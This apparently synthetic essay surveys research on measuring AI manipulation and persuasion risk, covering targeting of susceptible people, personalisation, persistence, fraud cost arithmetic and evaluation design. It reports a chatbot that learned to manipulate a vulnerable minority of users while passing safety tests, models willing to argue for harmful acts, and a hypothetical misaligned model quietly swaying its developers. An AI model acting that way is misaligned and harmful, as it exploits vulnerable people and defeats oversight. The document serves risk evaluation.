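Suppose a gang phones a bank's customers and tells them that their savings are in danger. The bank has 1,000 customers, 100 of whom are susceptible. In this invented example, 15 of the susceptible customers (15%) and five of the other 900 (about 0.56%) would pay if called. The gang would get 20 victims by calling everyone, or 15 by calling only the susceptible customers, which takes a tenth of the calls.

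A game that drew its players at random from these customers would produce a score of 2%. It would produce the same score if every customer had a 2% chance of paying.

| Whom the gang calls | Calls | Victims if 100 customers are susceptible | Victims if all customers are alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 customers at random | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| The 100 most susceptible | 100 | 15 | 2 |

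The two cases differ only when the gang can choose whom to call, which a game with randomly assigned players never tests. Such a game can even rank two models in the wrong order. A model that persuaded 3% of any group of customers would beat the 2% score, but it would get only three victims from 100 calls, however carefully the gang chose its targets.

Nobody can identify all the susceptible customers. If *s* is the share of people on the gang's list who are susceptible, then

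victims per 100 calls = 100 × [*s* × 0.15 + (1 − *s*) × 0.0056].

A random list, with *s* at 0.1, yields two victims, while a list on which half the people are susceptible yields nearly eight. So a gang can get almost four times as many victims as it would from a random list, even when half the people it targets aren't susceptible.

Targeting still matters when a model makes calls cheaply, because people who refuse to pay may report the call. The gang gets five more victims by calling everyone than by calling only the susceptible customers. But if one in a hundred of the people who refuse reports the call, the bank receives about ten reports instead of about one. Targeting matters even more in romance-baiting, where each attempt takes weeks.

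Manipulators choose targets by how much they stand to gain, as well as by susceptibility. A fraudster would rather persuade someone with large savings, and a party gains little from converting a voter in a seat it is certain to win. A game in which every target has $100, or the same codeword to say, leaves out these differences as well.

### A model that learned whom to manipulate

A model can learn to single out vulnerable people without anyone telling it to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on user ratings, such as a thumbs up or down (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and had it talk to simulated users. In the experiment on vulnerable users, another copy of the same model supplied the ratings.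 They then trained the chatbot to produce more replies like those in the best-rated sixteenth of conversations and fewer like those in the worst-rated sixteenth, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

In that experiment, the chatbot played a therapist to people with problems such as gambling, smoking or violence. Most users were independent-minded and didn't reward it for encouraging their bad habits. A minority did reward it, and their background notes implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the therapist. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

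Users came to the chatbot, and it chose which of them to manipulate. For a product with hundreds of millions of users, this may differ little from choosing whom to approach, since many vulnerable people will already be talking to it.

Standard safety tests failed to detect the change. Williams and colleagues gave the model two tests of sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, and one of toxic language. After training in which 2% of users were vulnerable, its scores were the same as before. These tests didn't include the cues that set off the behaviour, but even a test with realistic users could easily miss it. If an evaluator drew 50 users at random, the chance that none was vulnerable would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Adding safety examples to the training made the test scores more misleading, because they improved while the therapist remained about as harmful.

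The background notes made vulnerable users easy to recognise, so Williams and colleagues also tried other cues, with vulnerable users making up half the total. In one version, the only difference in the notes was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour even faster than it had with the notes about gullibility. An evaluator checking how a model treats people who seem gullible would miss such a trigger.

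In another version, both kinds of user began with identical messages, and the chatbot had to infer each user's kind from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% with the others. These rates would probably change if vulnerable users were rarer, because the chatbot would lose more good ratings by guessing wrong.

All the users were simulated, and real people may seldom give ratings as these did. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority who do would be enough. A more serious limitation for learning about fraud is that the chatbot got its good ratings by agreeing with people who already wanted to gamble or steal, which takes much less skill than talking a wary customer out of her savings. The experiment is better evidence that a model can learn whom to manipulate than that it can manipulate someone who resists.

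### Does it help to know the target?

Experiments have produced different estimates of how much knowing something about a person helps to persuade her. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this is partly because they define personalisation differently. A persuader may know a few demographic facts, a personality trait, or what someone has told it over several days, and there is little reason to expect these to be equally useful.

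The best-known result for demographic facts comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people held short debates on social and political issues, either with GPT-4 or with another participant. Some opponents were told the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that people would agree with it more after the debate were 81.2% higher than with a human opponent who lacked them.

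*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the 81.2% as the gain from personalisation, but the comparison changes two things at once, the opponent and the facts. Without the facts, GPT-4's odds were already an estimated 21.9% higher than the human opponent's. The gain from the facts alone is therefore

1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49,

or about 49%. That is still a large effect, but it only just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.04). Human opponents did no better with the facts than without them. And on the issues where opinions were strongest, GPT-4's advantage over human opponents was no longer significant even when it had the facts.

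Other researchers have found much smaller effects from personalisation. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts discuss their own experiment, in which a model tailored political messages to people's demographic details. The tailoring made the messages no more persuasive. They had tried only one model and one way of instructing it, so they regard the result as a possible lower bound. In the much larger British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, personalisation added less than half a point on a 100-point scale.

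Message length may explain part of the conflict. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it had to choose its argument carefully, and knowing someone's politics could help. A model that can write several paragraphs can include many arguments, and one of them may suit the listener by chance. People also reveal what they think during a long conversation, so a model that starts with no information about them soon has some. An experiment could test this by varying both the length of the replies and what the model knows about the listener.

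Earlier work on matching messages to personality found more consistent gains, though it used weaker models and single messages. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3 and ChatGPT wrote advertisements and political appeals for people with a particular trait, such as extraversion. Across seven studies with 1,788 participants, 30 of the 33 effects tested favoured the matched message, and 20 were statistically significant.

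In their most realistic study, the researchers already knew each participant's personality and had ChatGPT write an advertisement for that person's most pronounced trait. People who first saw a personalised advertisement for a weekend in Rome were willing to spend $117 more on the trip than people who first saw a generic one. For Nike trainers, personalisation made no significant difference.

Most of the other studies compared a message that suited the reader with messages written for different traits, not with a neutral one. This can exaggerate the benefit of personalisation, because a badly matched message may do worse than a generic one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that charity appeals addressed to the wrong demographic group did worse than generic ones. Correctly personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in only one of its two studies. Fraudsters face the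 same risk, since a caller who names the wrong bank would probably do worse than one who just says "your bank".

The results also depend on which outcome is measured. Matz and colleagues found stronger effects when they asked people how persuasive a message was than when they asked how much they would pay. In a stricter test, where each person saw only one message about each subject, the effect on ratings remained, but the effect on willingness to pay was no longer significant. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) found a similar gap in charity conversations, where changing a chatbot's emotional language and personality affected people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change their donations.

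A longer acquaintance might help a manipulator more than any of these facts. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Participants felt no closer to the two personalised versions of the chatbot than to the plain one, and accepted no more impossible suggestions from them. One personalised version received summaries of the earlier conversations, the other received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and the plain version received neither.

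After the first conversation, people were less willing to follow advice from the personalised chatbots. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that seems to know someone too soon may feel intrusive. But the chatbot with a memory had nothing to remember on the first day, so its instructions about how to personalise may have put people off. There were signs, though only in exploratory analyses, that memory made people accept more plausible suggestions and reveal more about themselves as the days passed. Nobody had told the chatbot to persuade anyone, so the experiment doesn't show what a dishonest adviser could do with the same knowledge.

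Personal facts can also help a persuader by making a message look genuine, whatever the argument. This is probably why emails personalised by a model got far more clicks than generic ones in the phishing experiment by Czybik and colleagues. A fraudster can use a personal fact to seem legitimate, whereas a political advocate who is open about his aim has less need to do so. Personalisation may therefore add much more to fraud than to mass political influence, and its small effects in political experiments are no reason to ignore it in tests of fraud.

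### What a game would need

To measure personalisation, a game needs targets who differ from one another and facts about them that the persuader can use. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that has both. Its simulated clients have their own personalities and ways of speaking, and the profiles for its debates draw on the activity of real Reddit users. The persuader, who normally can't see the profile, has three rounds to change the client's opinion, improve the client's outlook or get the client to do something, such as drive a friend to the airport.

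When Han and colleagues showed the profiles to ten models, the models' scores for persuasive effect in the debates rose by 18.24% on average. Inaccurate profiles had little effect, so the benefit seems to come from the facts and not merely from the instruction to use them. The gain may be smaller with real people, because a model told to play a practical, results-oriented person may stick to that description more closely than any such person would. Han and colleagues compared the simulated clients with the people they were based on, but only five people took part, in 50 conversations. The persuader's scores with the two groups correlated at about 0.45.

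Evaluators could separately measure how much accurate facts help and how much wrong ones hurt by having a model talk to comparable targets under three conditions: with correct facts about the target, with no facts, and with facts about somebody else.

Ψ-Bench doesn't measure targeting, because the persuader has to talk to whichever client it gets. A game could measure targeting by giving the model a few facts about each person in a large pool and letting it contact only some of them. The evaluator would then calculate

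targeting gain = (success rate with chosen targets) / (success rate with random targets).

A model that identified all 100 susceptible bank customers would have a gain of 7.5 (15% / 2%). A model that chose targets no better than chance would have a gain of 1, however persuasive it was. The evaluator should also report the two success rates, because a model could choose its targets expertly and still persuade hardly any of them.

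A realistic pool of targets is hard to create. If the designers label some profiles "gullible", the model only has to read the label. If they tie susceptibility to something arbitrary, such as favourite colour, a good score has no bearing on real victims. The profiles need facts that predict who yields in real life, so the designers need data from people. Organisations that train staff with fake phishing emails already collect some, because they record who clicks. Fraudsters could also use those records to find victims, so evaluators would have to keep the records, and any model trained on them, secure.

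## What do games miss about persistence and scale?

A manipulator can try the same target again tomorrow and use the same approach on thousands of other people. A persuasion game normally gives the model one conversation with one target and then starts afresh, so its score doesn't reflect the effects of repeated attempts or of reaching many people.

*Persistence* can mean repeated contact, as when a scammer texts a victim every morning for a month, or lasting effect, which is how long a change survives after contact stops. Either can occur without the other. A single conversation may change someone's mind permanently, while a chatbot that talks a man into a bet every evening may have no influence on him once he deletes the app.

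Threat models differ in whether they require prolonged contact, lasting effects, or both. A romance-baiting gang needs weeks of contact, but the victim's trust only has to last until her payment clears. A political campaign could manage with one conversation if the effect lasted until polling day. A model that gradually changed the culture of an AI company would need both prolonged contact and lasting effects.

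### Why the tenth conversation differs from the first

Suppose a scammer asks 100 strangers to put £5,000 into an investment, and one agrees. A more patient scammer asks another 100 only to try a free app, and 50 do. Twenty of those deposit £50, which he lets them withdraw at a profit, and five of the 20 then put in £5,000. A game based on the app request would give a score of 50%, and one based on the cold request for £5,000 would give 1%. The patient scammer gets £5,000 from 5% of his targets, because each small step gives them a reason to take the next.

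Trust also builds up over time. In the week-long WhatsApp experiment by Gressel and colleagues, the agent asked for nothing until the last day, whereas a model playing MakeMePay has ten rounds to build trust and get the payment.

Much of the evidence on how weeks of contact with an AI affect people comes from research on companionship. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it warm and personal with some participants and cold and formal with others. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points.

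Attachment, by contrast, increased over the month. Participants reported each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended, and their sadness grew faster with the warm versions, although the rise came mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. A rapport task that measures how someone feels after one chat would therefore overestimate a warm model's lasting appeal and fail to detect the attachment.

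The subject of the conversations had a larger effect than the model's warmth on people's reliance on the model and their willingness to share personal information, both of which would matter to a manipulator. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to emotional or political topics. In the first week, those who discussed emotional topics scored 7.2 points higher on reliance, which includes acting on the model's advice, and by the fourth week the difference was 10.1 points. Their lead in willingness to share personal information grew from about four points to more than nine. Yet compared with the people who discussed politics, they found the conversations less and less helpful. Nobody had told the model to exploit this reliance or openness, so the trial shows that an opportunity for manipulation develops but does not show that a manipulator could use it.

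Access to earlier chats didn't change how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model. Memory may be more useful to a manipulator for keeping a story consistent, or for bringing up a worry the target mentioned weeks earlier.

In a similar trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it for longer ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for how they had started. People chose how long to use it, so something else in their lives may explain both the heavy use and the loneliness. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. But if heavy use does isolate people, it leaves them with fewer friends who might question an investment.

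Neither trial was designed to measure persuasion from one session to the next. The *Talk2AI* dataset (2026) covers four waves of persuasive conversations between AI and 770 Italian adults, with measures of persuasion for each session. Researchers could use it to find out whether later conversations persuade people more or less than earlier ones.

More contact also gives a manipulator more chances to slip up. If a victim has a 5% chance of noticing something wrong in each conversation, she has a 40% chance of noticing by the tenth and a 79% chance by the thirtieth. MakeMeSay does penalise discovery, but the target can't take a day to think, look up the caller's name or ask a relative for advice. A model that can keep a secret for 30 turns might still contradict itself during a month of conversations.

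Simulated targets also respond to repetition, and the result depends on when the evaluator stops. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) put GPT-4o under ten rounds of pressure after it had made a correct medical decision. It typically first changed its answer between the fourth and sixth rounds, so a three-round test would probably have missed most of the changes. Simply disagreeing with GPT-4o changed its answer most often, but it usually soon changed back. Insisting on a particular wrong answer changed it less often, but the changes lasted longer and left GPT-4o with its lowest final accuracy, 84.1%. A game that ended at the first change would therefore have ranked the two tactics in the wrong order.

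### How long does a changed belief last?

The best-known evidence in 2024 that one conversation with a model could have a lasting effect came from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons for three rounds, or about eight minutes. In the first of two main experiments, belief fell 16.8 points more, on a 100-point scale, than among people who had discussed something unrelated. When the researchers asked again ten days and two months later, they found no significant change. About 14% of participants didn't complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had gone back to their original belief, the effect would have been 12.7 points.

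These figures predate a correction. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026 cover 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. The researchers maintain that belief fell by about 20% and that the drop persisted for two months, though only the first experiment had a two-month follow-up. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

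Political opinions seem to drift back much sooner. About two fifths of the effect remained after a month in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, and little remained after five to ten months in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue that illegal immigrants should pay the same reduced college fees as other residents of their state. About 57% of the resulting change in opinion remained five weeks later. A three-minute video of a teacher making the same case had about the same effect, both immediately and after five weeks, so this durability isn't unique to AI or to conversation.

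The conspiracy study differed in ways that may have helped the effect last. The chatbot responded to each person's own reasons, on a question of fact, and argued for the truth. A voter who has changed her mind about immigration goes back to friends and news that may push her the other way. It is risky to assume that a lie's effect would last two months because a correction's did, particularly if the target could later check the lie.

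### Two hundred attempts

Suppose an attacker needs a password from any one of a company's 200 employees, and a model has a 1% chance of getting it from each of them. A win rate of 1% would look reassuring in a developer's report. But if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87, or 87%.

Now suppose that a warning goes round after the 20th attempt and every later attempt fails. The attacker has had only 20 chances, so the figure becomes

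1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18, or 18%.

The model and its score are the same in both cases. The table adds two more possibilities, also with invented numbers.

| What happens after the 20th attempt | Chance of at least one success in 200 attempts |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 87% |
| A warning stops every later attempt | 18% |
| A warning cuts the chance per attempt to 0.1% | 32% |
| The model learns, and its chance per attempt rises to 2% | 98% |

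Real attempts are rarely independent, because the targets share defences. A spam filter that learns to catch one message will catch similar ones, and a developer that discovers one fraud can close the account behind all the others. A model makes it easy for an attacker to avoid some of these defences by sending all 200 messages in the same minute, before anyone can warn anyone else.

The attacker's attempts can also build on one another. A human con artist learns mostly from his own calls, whereas whoever runs a model can use what worked in any conversation to improve every copy. Most models don't learn from a conversation unless someone retrains them or lets them keep notes. But Hackenburg and colleagues did something similar when they used past conversations to train a model that picked the persuader's replies. In the AISI incident, later agents found and used instructions that an earlier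 one had left in public.

In a standard game, each new target has heard nothing about the previous games, and the model retains no information from them.

### Cost per success

One success may be enough for an attacker who wants a password, but a fraudster or propagandist usually wants many, and cares what each one costs:

cost per success = (cost per attempt) / (chance of success per attempt).

A model that does far worse in a game can still do more damage if it is cheap enough to run. Suppose a leading model costs £2 per attempt and succeeds 4% of the time, while a cheap one costs 10p and succeeds 1% of the time. With £1,000, a gang could make 500 attempts with the leading model and defraud 20 people, or make 10,000 attempts with the cheap one and defraud 100.

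If the gang also has to spend £5 to reach each target, the order reverses, and each victim costs £175 with the leading model (£7 / 0.04) and £510 with the cheap one (£5.10 / 0.01). Skill matters more when targets are expensive to reach. Failures may also hurt the gang, because the cheap model's 9,900 failed attempts would give banks many more chances to notice the fraud than the leading model's 480.

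In politics, reaching people seems to be the main expense. Chen, Kalla and colleagues spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements that invited people to talk to a chatbot, and got 55 conversations. Including about five cents to run the model, each conversation cost $3.68. If one conversation in 20 wins a vote, as their experiments suggested, each vote costs $74. When they paid people to talk, the estimate fell to about $50. The model accounts for only about $1 of the cost per vote, so a free model would hardly help a campaign, while one that was twice as persuasive would halve the cost.

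Estimates that leave out the cost of reaching people can be misleadingly low. *Tailored Truths* (2025) estimates that debating with a town of 50,000 people would cost around $50, assuming they can all be reached online. At $3.68 a conversation, it would cost $184,000. The supply of people who are cheap to reach is also limited. The survey site Prolific was the cheapest source of conversations that Chen, Kalla and colleagues tried, but it had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for an estimated 5,500 votes.

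Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimate that a vote won through ordinary video advertisements costs $100, which makes the chatbot look cheap. But they assumed that an advertisement would have only 1% of its experimental effect in real life, the lowest figure any of 12 experts gave them, while the chatbot would keep all of its effect. With the experts' median figure of 14%, a vote won by advertising would cost about $7. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, and their estimates are better evidence about what affects the cost than about which method is cheaper.

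### Do slow harms leave time to respond?

Persistence and scale may be less worrying because a manipulation campaign takes time, and people can respond while it is going on. Google uses this argument to advise against stronger theft protection for models that reach its manipulation level, but its framework cites no evidence that the harm would be slow or that society could defend itself.

Slowness helps only if somebody notices the harm in time and can act. If thieves steal a model, the developer probably won't be able to do this, because the thieves can remove the model's safeguards and run it where nobody can close their account. Society's other defences would then have to provide nearly all the protection.

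Those defences have a reasonable chance against mass political influence, since a campaign takes months and much of it is public. AI can also help the defenders. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes experiments in which a chatbot countered conspiracy theories soon after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. But a chatbot that debunks has the same difficulty attracting voters as one that misleads them. If a campaign waits until the last few weeks so that its effect doesn't fade before the vote, its opponents also have the least time to respond.

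With fraud, each theft may take only minutes, even if a wave of thefts builds up over months. Warnings and bank checks can protect later victims but come too late for the first ones. Romance-baiting gives a friend or a bank weeks to step in, but that time helps little if the victim has told nobody about the relationship.

The argument is weaker when a minister has a secretly biased assistant. The manipulation may take months, but it happens in private, and each piece of advice may look reasonable on its own. Officials would have to compare the advice with an independent source to notice the slant. If they noticed only after the minister had acted, they could perhaps repeal a bad tax but not undo a war.

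Google applies the argument only to misuse, so it doesn't claim that slowness would protect an AI company from its own misaligned model. Extra time could help such a model. If the model gradually made a team less cautious, the people best placed to notice would be the ones whose judgement it was changing. Outside auditors might notice, if they didn't rely on the same model to check its work.

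## What would tests built from the threat models look like?

An evaluator who starts from a threat model picks the harm first, then looks for the closest thing to it that she can safely test on real people. To study whether a chatbot could cheat people out of their savings, for example, she can test whether it talks volunteers into staking a $1 bonus on a risky fund. Akbulut and colleagues took this approach with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025.

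### Policies, investments and supplements

Their project consisted of nine studies, one on each of three topics (public policy, finance and health) in each of three countries (the UK, the US and India). The 10,101 participants, recruited through online job platforms, first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read "flip cards" with short arguments. The rest exchanged at least five messages with the model, which argued for a side the researchers chose. They told the model to manipulate in half of these conversations and gave it only a covert goal in the other half. The cards also favoured one side, so the comparison measures the effect of conversation beyond that of slanted reading.

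Participants then gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus ($3 in the US) to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, and could ask to see an adviser or stake another $1 on their choice. In the health studies, they compared a mild supplement with a stronger one that had side effects, and could ask for advice or trade some of their bonus for a few days' supply. The groups, funds and supplements were invented, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

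The table gives the share of participants who changed, calculated from the published counts. "Strengthened" participants began neutral or on the favoured side and moved at least half the remaining distance towards it. "Switched" participants began on the other side and crossed the midpoint.

| Domain and outcome | Flip cards | Model with a covert goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
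| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: switched | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: switched | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: switched | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios. In finance, 316 people strengthened their belief after talking to the model that had instructions to manipulate, and 328 did not. For the cards, the numbers were 99 and 489. The odds ratio is therefore

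(316 / 328) / (99 / 489) = 4.76.

The equivalent figure was 1.46 in public policy and 1.04 in health, but the model's apparent order of effectiveness, with finance first and health last, depends heavily on the cards. After the manipulative conversations, 59% of people strengthened their belief in the health domain, compared with 49% in finance. Health still had the lower figure of 1.04 because its cards worked much better than the finance cards. The health cards were reviews from a focus group, which Akbulut and colleagues suggest people may have found more appealing than analysts' opinions. Someone selling a dubious supplement might therefore have done as well with invented reviews as with a chatbot.

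Changes in belief didn't always lead to action. In policy, significantly more people changed their beliefs and signed petitions with either version of the model than with the cards, but not significantly more donated. In finance, both versions got more people to stake their bonus, but not to see an adviser. In health, neither had a significant effect on what people did.

### More manipulation, but not reliably more success

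In policy conversations, telling the model to manipulate raised the share of its replies with a manipulative technique from 8.8% to 30.3%, but did not make it significantly more successful. In finance, the model told to manipulate strengthened significantly more beliefs, and in health it made more people switch. The researchers counted techniques only in the policy conversations, so it isn't clear whether the techniques explain the model's success in finance and health.

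Some techniques may have backfired. People were less likely to change their beliefs or act when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their beliefs when it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear because people were already resisting it.

The counts are also uncertain because another language model did the counting. Experts judged it correct on 94.8% of clear examples, but it matched lay raters on only 57.3% of a harder set. On a small sample from that harder set, experts agreed with the model more than with the lay raters, but not closely with either.

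Results also differed between countries. Participants in India were more likely than those in the UK and the US to sign petitions, donate and pay for supplements, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs in those domains. Testing only beliefs, or only Americans, would not have revealed this difference.

### What even a realistic test leaves out

Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments caused no real harm, used only text and involved one person at a time. They did not test highly personalised techniques aimed at vulnerable people, or conversations about companionship and romance. They also tested the model only as the manipulator, not as a tool for writing propaganda that other people spread. Their results are therefore weak evidence about a phone scam in a synthetic voice, a month of romance-baiting or a network of fake news sites.

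Participants also could not leave the browser window, because they might have discovered that the campaign groups were fictitious. This restriction was necessary for the experiment, but it stopped participants from looking things up, which is one of the best defences against manipulation.

King says the project produced the first validated toolkit for measuring this kind of manipulation "in the real world". According to a more accurate note in the same announcement, behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. But Google DeepMind has released the materials, so other researchers can repeat the studies with other models. It also plans to test audio, video and models that act on their own.

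### A human study before a release

Google DeepMind used an earlier, smaller study of this kind in its decision to release Gemini 3 Pro. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an experiment with 610 people in the UK. The model did better than cards on most measures, but not significantly better than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also stayed well below the "alert threshold", which Google sets below its manipulation level as an early warning.

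A difference between two models that isn't statistically significant can mean that they are equally manipulative or that the study was too small to tell. In their February 2026 critique, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues point out that the estimated odds of switching sides had more than doubled from one model to the next, with very wide error bars. They think the newer model was most likely more persuasive, but the data are too uncertain to establish either that it was or that the models are equal.

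A rough calculation shows how large such a study needs to be. Suppose the old model changes the minds of 30% of people who start out opposed, and the new one doubles the odds, raising the share to 46%. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a 95% chance of detecting any effect that matters for safety, which would take about 230 initially opposed people per model. Fewer than half of participants in the policy studies by Akbulut and colleagues began opposed, so more than 500 people would have to talk to each model.

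The choice of topic also matters. The release study measured two kinds of action, petitions and donations, which suggests that it covered only public issues. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives 3.6 as the highest odds ratio for both Gemini 3 Pro and its successor, and reports that the successor did not reach the alert threshold. In the larger project, Gemini 3 Pro's odds ratio in finance was 4.76. Google DeepMind doesn't say what the threshold is, so we can't tell whether a finance study would have changed the assessment.

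### Why a game needs its own evidence of transfer

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that none of their three domains is highly predictive of the others, even though the domains had much in common, including the model, the type of participant and the length of the conversation. MakeMeSay, a game in which one chatbot tries to get another to say a codeword, has far less in common with any of them. Anyone who treats a MakeMeSay score as evidence about investment fraud therefore needs to show that the score predicts something about it.

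The nine studies show that the size of the effect varies between domains, but they tested only one model, so they can't show whether the ranking of models varies too. The model that manipulates people best about investments may also manipulate them best about supplements. If so, a test in one domain could still rank models correctly for another.

To find out, researchers would have to test the same models in both a game and a human study and compare the rankings. With five models, the correlation would have to be at least 0.88 to be statistically significant. With 15, a correlation of 0.51 would be enough, but at 500 people per model, the human study would need 7,500 participants. Akbulut and colleagues recruited more than that. If the results held for newer models, one such project could establish whether a game is worth running for years afterwards.

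### Will the model try?

The Attempt to Persuade Eval, by Kowal and colleagues, measures models' willingness to persuade with 600 claims, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control over AI, and clearly harmful acts such as murder or torture. The model has three rounds to argue for each claim with a simulated user. Another model then labels whether each message attempts to persuade, and refusals count separately. The test takes about ten minutes to run on a commercial model.

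GPT-4o's rate of attempts on the harmful claims ranged from 56% to 74% with different simulated users and labelling models. Human labels matched the automatic ones 84% of the time.

The test exposed a gap in models' safety training. GPT-4o refused all 100 direct requests for help with a harmful act, but it tried to persuade someone else to commit the act in 59 of 100 cases.

In the February 2026 update, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion on fewer than 10% of the clearly harmful claims. Gemini 3 Pro did so on almost all of them, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With more time to reason before answering, Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell from about 90% to about 25%, while the rates for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 did not change.

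Willingness matters most when the actor, such as an extremist group with little technical skill, depends on a company's model and can't get around its refusals. It matters less for a government that can run an open-weight model, or for anyone who can retrain a commercial one. After Kowal and colleagues retrained GPT-4o to remove its safeguards, it refused no more than 2% of the harmful claims in any category.

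The test reveals little about ordinary political influence, because nearly all the models tested in 2025 were willing to argue about controversial issues. A test for fraud would have to use requests like those gangs actually make, such as for a week of friendly messages. A test for the minister's assistant would check whether a model follows a supplier's secret instruction to mislead its own user, a kind of request not found among the 600.

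The claims about human control seem relevant to a misaligned model, but in the test someone asks the model to argue for them. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from a model covertly building trust for its own purposes. A better test would give the model an ordinary goal that an employee is blocking, leave persuasion out of the instructions, and record what the model does.

### Comparing fraudsters with and without a model

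An uplift trial measures what a model adds to what an actor could already do. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that the label "uplift study" doesn't specify the design, the quantity to be estimated or the direction of the effect, so researchers need to state all three.

Biologists have already run such trials. In one that Google DeepMind describes, Panoplia Laboratories randomly assigned novices to use either language models or only the internet, and measured how well they did at physical laboratory work. The same design could test how much models help novices commit fraud. Researchers would recruit people with no experience of fraud and ask them to write phishing emails, either with a model or with only ordinary tools. The model alone would write a third set of emails. The emails would go to employees who had agreed to occasional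 phishing drills, and anyone who fell for an email would reach a harmless training page.

The researchers would have to choose carefully which outcome to measure. Writing one email by hand took Heiding and colleagues about 34 minutes, which allows 14 in an eight-hour day. At the 24.2% click rate that Czybik and colleagues found for handwritten personalised emails, those 14 emails would get between three and four clicks. Someone using a model to send 200 emails a day would get 20 clicks at the models' rate of 10.0%. The uplift is therefore a factor of about 0.4 per email but nearly 6 per day. The researchers should report the daily figure, because a gang cares about its daily takings.

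Two experiments suggest how to include personalisation and persistence. In *Engineered Persuasion*, participants supplied details of their own work, which a model used to write the phishing messages. This avoided collecting private information without permission, although people who have just described their job may be quick to recognise a message based on it. Gressel and colleagues had participants chat with two partners for a week before telling them that one was an AI. Adding a third partner, a person using a model as an assistant, would show whether a scammer with AI does better than either a scammer or an AI alone.

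These designs have ethical limits. Targets who know exactly what to expect become wary, so researchers have to hide something, and targets can be hurt to learn that a friend of several weeks was part of an experiment. A successful trial also teaches some of its participants to defraud people. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes keep sensitive plans in a restricted-access register, which would protect the methods but not stop the trials from training novices.

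Researchers also can't recruit a representative sample of criminals. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) says a representative sample is probably impossible in its field, and recommends recording who the participants are so that researchers can see how different people use AI. A study of fraud that uses students might overstate how much AI helps professional fraudsters, who already know what works.

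### Looking for harm after release

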